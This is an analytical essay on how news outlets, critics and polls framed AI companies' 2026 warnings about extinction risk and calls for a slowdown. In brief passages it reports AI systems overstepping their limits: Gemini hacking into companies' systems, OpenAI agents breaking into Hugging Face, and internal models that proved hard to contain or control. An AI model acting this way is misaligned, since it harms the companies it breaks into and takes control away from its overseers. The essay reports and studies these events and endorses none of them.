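The administration's position was less absolute by the end of the autumn. A White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But on November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

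Two of the largest developers, Google and Meta, did not sign the Paris Call, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in November. Declining to sign one declaration is weaker evidence of opposition than Trump's and Sacks's statements.

### A second essay and frightened employees

In November, Amodei outlined US legislation based on his proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

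The essay also explains how Amodei thinks the race to the top works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is the safety-pays claim applied to hiring, and the mechanism could work even if customers never noticed the practice.

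The evidence for this mechanism is Amodei's recollection. In a December 2 reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the idea but pointed out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety work whether or not it affected the candidate's decision. Researchers could test the mechanism by having a neutral party ask candidates for their reasons, then checking whether rivals adopt the practices that candidates name most often.

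Amodei acknowledged that a leading company can do more to pull others toward better practices, but also speeds up the field by being ahead. In a footnote, he added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz used this point to argue that Anthropic has less reason to race for first place if it can influence its rivals from second.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without limits fits that description. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week as the Pentagon refusal.

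On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

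Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would reduce sales but might not improve safety, because the company could stay in the race by using each model to help build the next, and outsiders would know less about what it had built. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

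"Many employees" is imprecise, and people who talk to reporters about their fears are probably more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of everyone at both companies, published whatever the results, would be far more informative.

The two rivals did act together in early December, but on a much narrower issue. *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research after they told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Competitors can evidently agree to keep a specific danger secret, but they would have to give up much more to agree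 to improve their models more slowly.

### How four outlets explained the same events

*The Wall Street Journal*, Axios, the AP and Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, each gave these events a different main explanation.

The *Journal*'s article framed the warnings as a conflict between money and safety. Hindustan Times republished it as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026), with a summary saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward stock listings "even as they admit they could lose control" of their systems. The word "admit" implies that the warnings were confessions that hurt the companies.

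Mills, at Axios, focused more on the size of the incentives. The article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and they will have to outpace competitors to earn that back. Mills's account suggests that even people with good intentions may be unable to stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that employees keep asking one another, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

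The AP began by asking what the companies had to gain. It answered that they stood to gain influence over policy before the midterm elections, and money from stock market listings at a time when investors were nervous. It said the companies had used Coxon's post to present themselves as "cautious market leaders".

Global Times alleged "an ulterior motive", which was to maintain market dominance. It quoted several Chinese analysts who agreed, along with Sacks. It then praised China's open models, which it said account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. Those models compete with the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies the article accused of self-interest.

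The table shows which of the four claims each of the four articles makes. "Unclear" again means that the reader has to infer the claim. For the *Journal*, the table covers only the headline and summary.

| Outlet | Main explanation | Trade-off | Race | Safety-pays | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | Money against safety | yes | unclear | no | no |
| Axios | Incentives too large to resist | yes | yes | unclear | no |
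| Associated Press | What the companies stand to gain | no | no | unclear | yes |
| Global Times | Market dominance | yes | no | unclear | yes |

One article can't represent an outlet, and another coder might disagree with some of these entries. For example, Global Times gets a "yes" for the trade-off claim because it quotes an analyst on the costs of safety testing, but the analyst is talking about smaller companies.

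Even so, the outlets differed greatly in emphasis. The *Journal* and Axios took the danger fairly seriously and asked why companies might not stop. The AP and Global Times asked why the companies were talking about danger at all. The AP called the threats "unproven", and Global Times conceded in passing that some safety concerns were legitimate, but neither spent much space on whether Amodei's fears were reasonable. As Entman's point about omission suggests, a reader of either could come away with firm views about the executives' motives and no idea whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

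Trump said a slowdown would help China, while the analysts in Global Times said it would preserve American superiority. They were reacting to different parts of the plan. Limits on American developers could help China, but Amodei also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and cracking down on the copying of American models.

### Three versions of the marketing claim

People who doubt the companies' motives mean at least three different things, and each version has its own best advocate.

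One version of this criticism is that warnings about AI's dangers advertise its power. Belsunces Gonçalves makes the best case for this, arguing that frightening visions of AI keep investors interested just as well as hopeful ones do. By this reasoning, an AI clever enough to destroy humanity must also be clever enough to handle a company's accounts. The timing of Amodei's September essay added to the suspicion. According to Global Times, it appeared the day after Reuters disclosed that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion. The June calls for a slowdown had similarly coincided with the companies' IPO filings.

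A different complaint is that talk of distant danger distracts from present harm. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this case. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the AP, while risks that exist today get less attention. Her example was military AI, which she said people already use to kill. Gebru and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the 2023 pause letter. Shoker's argument doesn't depend on anyone having planned the distraction, since the companies benefit either way.

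Sacks and Global Times prefer the version in which regulation shuts out rivals. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University's China Institute, told Global Times that testing, audits and compliance impose costs that established companies can absorb and newer ones can't.

If every developer had to spend $20 million a year hosting a team of evaluators, the cost would be negligible for Anthropic, which took in almost $17 billion in a single quarter. A startup with revenue of $50 million a year would have to spend 40% of it. An exemption for small developers would remove that burden.

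### Scott Alexander's reply

On October 15 Alexander argued that all three versions were "clearly false". He gave three reasons.

The first is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and people who left companies to speak out. Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneer who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

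This is strong evidence that companies didn't invent the fear, though researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and academics can also benefit when their field seems important. Hinton isn't fully an outsider either, because he worked at Google until 2023. But these weaknesses don't come close to explaining why so many people with no AI products to sell would express this fear if it were only marketing.

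Alexander's second reason is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Amodei wasn't working in technology then and OpenAI didn't exist, so their concern at the time can't have been a plan to raise share prices in 2026.

Finally, Alexander says that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Howell (2026), who is much more hostile to the companies, noticed the same problem. In *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, Howell wrote that they had "rubbished their own product" just before planning to sell shares, the opposite of what one would expect, and concluded that they must be desperate.

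The political response supports Alexander here. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British member of parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause advanced AI. These ideas could cost the companies far more than anything Amodei proposed. But companies sometimes follow bad plans, so showing that a plot would be foolish doesn't prove that nobody tried it.

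The reply's bigger weakness is that people can use sincere beliefs for gain. Amodei may have feared superintelligence since 2013 and also noticed in 2026 that a coordinated slowdown would benefit a company in first place. His long record shows that he didn't make up the danger, but it does little to explain why he called for a slowdown or why he did so in 2026.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made this criticism without alleging a plot. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf noted that Amodei was very concerned about AI yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf concluded that nobody should leave the pace of AI to the AI industry, a conclusion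 that would hold even if every executive were honest.

It's also easy to find a selfish motive for any position, so finding one doesn't explain why someone holds it. A company in front might want a slowdown to protect its lead, and a company behind might want one to catch up. Musk was behind when he signed the pause letter in 2023, and critics suspected him of wanting time. Amodei says a pause made little sense that year, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. His company was also behind OpenAI then. Critics who consider it selfish to support a pause from behind should count opposing one from behind as evidence of sincerity, but few would.

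### What the record shows

Each version of the marketing claim does rule some things out.

If companies warn about danger mainly to make their products look powerful, their leaders can be expected to sound more frightened in public than in private, describe the danger most vividly to investors, and avoid admitting failures that make them look incompetent. A sincere but cautious executive would do roughly the reverse.

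Most of the evidence suggests that the company leaders were sincere. Coxon says executives express more fear in private than in public, and the employees in Axios's November report were worried about models the public had never seen. Anthropic's securities filing was also more guarded about extinction than Amodei's public statements. Coxon is only one witness to what executives say privately, and lawyers tone down filings, but all three pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

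The companies also disclosed several embarrassing failures that September, which *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists. On September 10 Anthropic described how people had repeatedly got around its safeguards. On September 16 OpenAI reported further breaches by its models, and two days later Google announced that Gemini had hacked into three companies' systems in May. Some people might be impressed by an agent that can break into other companies' systems, but it's harder to see what a company gains by reporting that its safeguards don't work.

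By contrast, OpenAI boasted about safety when it was plainly advertising. In early September, it described GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". That fits the claim that safety is profitable much better than it fits the idea that danger sells.

If talk of extinction works as a distraction, companies would talk about distant dangers instead of present ones, and attention to present harms would fall when such talk increases. An executive who was sincerely worried about both would discuss both. But one who was sincerely worried only about extinction would sound the same as one who wanted to distract people, so it is almost impossible to establish the motive from public statements.

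Amodei's essay only partly fits the prediction. It centers on an attack that had already happened. The risks Amodei names at the start include cyberattacks and economic disruption, but not military AI (Shoker's main example) or the environmental effects of data centers.

Lichtenberg's account suggests that anger about data centers helped Coxon's warning spread. If so, the two concerns may strengthen each other instead of competing for attention. Counting articles about surveillance, military AI and data centers before and after September 8 would show whether coverage of these topics fell. Experiments can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

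A company that wants to use regulation to shut out rivals should support rules that are expensive for everyone, a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. A company that mainly wants safety should accept rules that restrict it more than its rivals.

By this test, Anthropic's position in November does not show a selfish motive on two important points. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. The limits he proposed would also apply mainly to frontier developers. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while slower companies caught up.

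On foreign competition, however, Amodei supports chip export controls and measures against copying American models, which would hurt the Chinese companies that sell cheaper alternatives. The antitrust exemption also deserves some suspicion, because competitors allowed to discuss slowing down could easily use the talks to discuss other matters. A narrow exemption with a government observer present would reduce that worry, but Amodei wrote that governments need only permit the talks.

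The third version is the most plausible, at least in a mild form. Amodei could sincerely fear Chinese AI and want a slowdown, while favoring policies on both that happen to help Anthropic. Private lobbying records would be better evidence than essays, particularly if they showed Anthropic opposing a rule that was good for safety and bad only for Anthropic.

### Why share prices are poor evidence

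Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when Coxon resigned and Amodei published his September essay. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. The marketing claim, popularly summarized as a "conspiracy to boost the stock," therefore can't be tested by checking whether the companies' share prices rose in response to those two events.

Share prices also vary too much from day to day to show clearly whether a warning about extinction raises them. If a company's shares typically move by about 3% in a day and a warning adds 1% to their value, nobody could pick out that effect on a single day. A researcher would need about 36 comparable warnings to detect an average effect of 1% clearly, and no company has issued that many on days without other important news.

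Even a clear rise wouldn't identify the cause, because investors might expect that an agreement to slow down would reduce competition. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because investors might fear the technology or expect slower growth. Neither result would show what the executives intended, since a warning meant as advertising might fail and an honest one might make money by accident.

People can cite Anthropic's own share sale as evidence either that fear of AI helps companies raise money or that it hurts them. The company reportedly hoped in September to raise $100 billion, and it raised $81.3 billion in November. That was the largest share sale in history, but about $19 billion less than the reported goal. The early estimate may also simply have been too high.

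## How the framing affects public understanding

People who read that AI companies are putting money before safety may end up with different beliefs from people who read that the companies' warnings are a sales tactic, or both groups may keep the opinions they started with. Polls can help measure what people believe about profit and safety, and experiments can help test whether seeing a particular frame changes those beliefs. There is much less evidence on whether any change lasts.

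### What people believe about AI companies

About six in ten US adults weren't confident in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The survey also found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

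People can have low confidence in AI companies without believing that they put profit first. They might think the companies are incompetent, or that nobody could make this technology safe. The Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public awareness of AI risks, came a little closer to measuring that belief in June 2025, when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of respondents thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

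*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey item on whether the creators of AI "put safety over profits". This wording assumes that the two compete. A person who believes that companies make AI safe because safety helps sell it has no obvious way to answer.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) has the best figures on the marketing claim, at least on the version about regulation. On June 18 and 19, 2026, the polling company asked 1,690 US adults about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 15% said both motives were equally important. The other 33% weren't sure.

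People who suspect the companies' motives don't necessarily think the danger is invented. In the same poll, 43% were suspicious, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Even if the other 11% were all suspicious, more than 70% of the suspicious people supported review. David Sacks and other critics of a slowdown cite the companies' self-interest as a reason to resist new rules, but most people who share their suspicion evidently want rules anyway.

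Distrust of companies may also affect people's views on policy less than the profit-versus-safety story suggests. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries including the United States, China and India, found that people who considered AI a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, but trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support. These findings are only correlational, but if they reflect cause and effect, convincing people that AI is dangerous would do more to win support for regulation than convincing them that its makers are greedy.

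### Safer but slower

Pollsters often build the trade-off claim into their questions. Between April 25 and May 5, 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness, asked US adults whether the government should keep its rules on data security and AI safety, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or put speed first and accept fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

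YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens whether AI should be more regulated, without mentioning any downside to regulation. The table compares the two.

| | No cost in the question | Cost in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pollster | YouGov | Gallup |
| Dates | March 31 to April 2, 2026 | April 25 to May 5, 2025 |
| Cautious answer | AI should be much more regulated (48%) or somewhat more regulated (27%) | Keep rules for AI safety and data security |
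| What caution costs | Nothing stated | Slower development |
| Total choosing caution | 75% | 80% |

Slightly more people chose caution when it had a downside than when it didn't. Other differences between the questions could explain this unexpected result. Keeping existing rules is a smaller step than adding new ones, and "data security" is popular in itself.

The 80% also doesn't show how many people believe that safety slows AI down. Suppose one person thinks safety rules slow development but are worth it, while another, like the AI practitioner Davood, sees no trade-off. Both would choose the rules, the second because the slowdown seems imaginary. Gallup's question measures what people would prefer if the trade-off existed, so a journalist who cites the 80% as proof that the public sees a conflict between safety and speed is mistaking the pollster's assumption for the public's belief.

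The alternative offered can matter even more than the cost. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. When voters had to choose between a local ban on data centers and data centers with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with safety rules and other protections, 38% chose the identically worded ban.

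The same poll also covered a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report that most voters preferred a ban, and an opponent that only about a fifth did.

Some conclusions don't depend much on the wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, always well ahead of the alternative. The institute's title suggests that it welcomed this result, and it recruited respondents from opt-in panels. But Gallup and YouGov also found large majorities for caution, so neither the sponsor nor the sampling is likely to explain all of the support.

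### Adding China to the question

Two polls from 2025 suggest that mentioning China as a reason for speed makes little difference to people's preference for caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% favored moving fast. In a December Fox News poll that presented speed as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, about 8 in 10 registered voters still preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred speed (Balara, 2025).

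The answers differ when caution could mean falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September 2026 Politico poll on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries in order to reduce the risk from AI. Respondents were split, even though 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep a lead.

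In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research conducted from April 3 to 7, 2026. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. A survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 had a similar result when the stated downside was that American companies would be less competitive globally.

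"Stricter rules" may sound milder than "slow down", which could explain why Change Research's result differs from Politico's. The polls also used different samples, five months apart, and Politico's came soon after Trump attacked the idea of a slowdown. Without percentages, it's hard to know how far apart the results are, since a majority can be 51%. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one of them.

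Questions about losing a lead to China also assume that the United States has one, which many Americans doubt. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People who think China is ahead might reject a slowdown because the United States is already behind, or accept one because it has no lead to lose.

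Most people want both safety and American leadership when they don't have to choose. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, so at least 59% must have wanted both.

But not everyone who wants to lead in AI considers it a high priority. In the Pew Research Center survey, 43% said leading the world in AI was extremely or very important, and 34% said it was somewhat important. Together that is 77%, almost the same as Gallup's figure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54% to 34%.

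A September 2026 poll by The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked about each goal separately instead of forcing a choice between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could express these priorities without first accepting the race claim or the trade-off claim.

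### Changes between 2025 and 2026

Overall concern about AI hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June of both years, "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% in 2026. Both figures have a margin of error (1.8 points for 2026), so the rise could easily be due to chance.

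Trust in companies may have slipped slightly. In an annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. That question covers every business that uses AI, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, describes trust in the technology itself as low and largely unchanged.

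Two polls about the pace of AI seem to show that opinion also stayed the same through the dramatic summer of 2026:

| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast or too quickly | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow or too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | not reported |

Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. The polls' matching headline figures don't establish that public opinion stayed the same, because Pew counted people who weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC results picked one of the three answers. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in the later AP-NORC poll. Opinion could have shifted toward approval of the current pace, or people who were unsure may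 have chosen "about right" when they had to pick an answer.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They assigned headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. This avoided a problem with polls, which can't show whether news coverage caused anyone's opinion because people choose what they read.

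In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening texts about existential risks, a second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

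The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First | Second | Third |
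|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three of the tests would probably look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

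The headlines clearly made people take existential risk more seriously, though only modestly. The increase was 0.28 on a five-point scale, as if 28 people in 100 had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. Participants still considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, though its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

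The experiments test whether individuals become less concerned, but the distraction argument is also about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could crowd out bias or surveillance even if every reader remained worried about all three. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the results do not settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

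### Which messages people find compelling

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages each time.

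Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk came last overall. The researchers, who want to mobilize the public, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They suggest existential risk came last because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

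This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether a message changes what they believe. A theme that ranks last can still be persuasive, so the ranking is compatible with what Hoes and Gilardi showed, which is that existential-risk headlines change beliefs.

Events have also weakened the argument that such warnings can't attract attention. Trippenbach and colleagues noted that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Less than a year after their paper, Jacob Coxon's resignation post about extinction had well over 100 million views. The researchers could still be right about mobilization, since viewing a post is not the same as signing a petition or voting.

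Neither study tested the profit-versus-safety frame. Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of danger, and none of the six themes in the message test was about companies' motives. The studies therefore can't show whether calling a warning "marketing" makes people less afraid of AI or only less trusting of the company, or whether the race claim makes people more willing to excuse the company.

An experiment could test fairly directly how framing affects public understanding. All participants would read the same report that a company had released a powerful model after a short safety review. One group would get no explanation. Other groups would each read one reason: that testing costs money, that a rival was about to launch, or that customers had asked for a safer product and the company believed it had delivered one. Two separate groups would read an executive's warning about AI, and one of them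 would also read a critic calling it a sales tactic. Participants would rate the danger, the company's honesty and the need for regulation separately, because a frame could change one of these without changing the others.

### How AI professionals handle trade-offs

Unlike ratings on a scale, interviews can show how people use frames when they reason. Anthis and colleagues conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They structured the conversations around topics from their collections of newspaper articles and Twitter posts, so they could ask about ideas common in public discussion while letting interviewees raise their own.

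When interviewers asked participants about trade-offs between things they valued, many described the problem in a way that made it easier to live with. Melissa rejected the interviewer's word "sacrifice" and preferred to talk about priorities "in terms of urgency". Charles reframed the question as one about what parents pass on to their children, and asked which social values people wanted to give up for technology.

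Participants consistently placed responsibility for trade-offs with other people and institutions. Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, described telling decision-makers that their goals competed and that "we will not be holding either choice against you". Diana expected companies to hire people from outside the field to make such decisions. Erik, who blocked his company's scholarship project, was unusual in making a trade-off himself.

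The profit-versus-safety story could affect behavior inside companies. An engineer who believes that competition sets the pace of development, for example, may feel there is no decision to make. The interviews show that people think in similar ways about other trade-offs, such as fairness against accuracy, but not that the story caused anyone to act differently.

Participants also used frames to decide whether AI development should speed up or slow down. Those who wanted caution tended to talk about bias, environmental damage or the power of large companies. Deepak, for example, compared AI companies to the British industrialists who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold the finished cloth back to India. Some who favored faster development described ethics as already settled or as somebody else's subject. Others saw AI as a cure for human failings; Raymond hoped it might pull people out of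 a "downward spiral".

People who engaged with the moral questions usually stressed either benefits or risks rather than weighing them together. Strong language could also make people stop listening. Describing his reaction to words like "catastrophic", Sergio said, "I switch off completely." Trippenbach and colleagues would predict this reaction, but it comes from one person.

These interviews provide no basis for estimating how common a view is. Anthis and colleagues invited people who attended online AI events on LinkedIn and mentioned AI in their profiles, then interviewed those who agreed to take part unpaid. All participants spoke English, 77% were male, and half lived in the United States. They were probably more senior and more active in AI networks than most people in the field. The sample would also exclude people too busy racing a competitor to attend online events.

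The 57 interviews involved only 44 people, because 13 of them gave interviews in both years. Even if Anthis and colleagues had picked those 44 at random, a view that half of them held could plausibly be shared by anywhere from 35% to 65% of the profession. Because the conversations were flexible, a person who didn't mention the race claim may not have been asked about it.

### Whether a change lasts

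Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions in the same session that participants saw the headlines, and reported no follow-up. They also excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment, so the three studies can't show what a participant believed weeks later. The effects on opinion could be lasting or could have worn off within a day.

Measuring lasting effects takes many more people than measuring immediate ones. If ratings on a five-point scale typically differ from the average by about 1.1 points, a researcher needs roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 points. If half the effect has faded a month later, detecting it takes about 1,000 people per group, because halving an effect quadruples the sample required. The starting sample must be larger still, because some participants will drop out before the follow-up.

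Interviews with the same people two years apart show that they don't always keep the same frame. In 2021, Simon, who worked in sales, said AI systems had so many layers that nobody was fully accountable for them. In 2023, he said a computer was only as biased as the data people put into it, which assigns responsibility more clearly. He may have changed his mind or been answering a slightly different question.

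Polls offer some indirect evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various surveys since ChatGPT's release, concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%, despite repeated public warnings. If each wave of warnings had a lasting effect, concern should have risen. However, nearly everyone may have heard the basic idea by 2023, leaving later warnings little to add.

It is too early to tell whether the events of September 2026 were different. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of people were concerned about a threat to human survival. That is higher than 60%, but the questions differed, and the poll came only three weeks after Coxon's post. Even then, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.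 This matches the ranking Hoes and Gilardi found two years earlier.

Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could ask people who answered the June 2026 survey the same questions again in 2027. It could also ask where they get their news and whether they think AI companies put profit before safety. This would show whether the same individuals had become more worried and whether they stayed that way. It wouldn't prove that the coverage changed anyone's mind, because people who followed the September warnings closely will differ from those who didn't.
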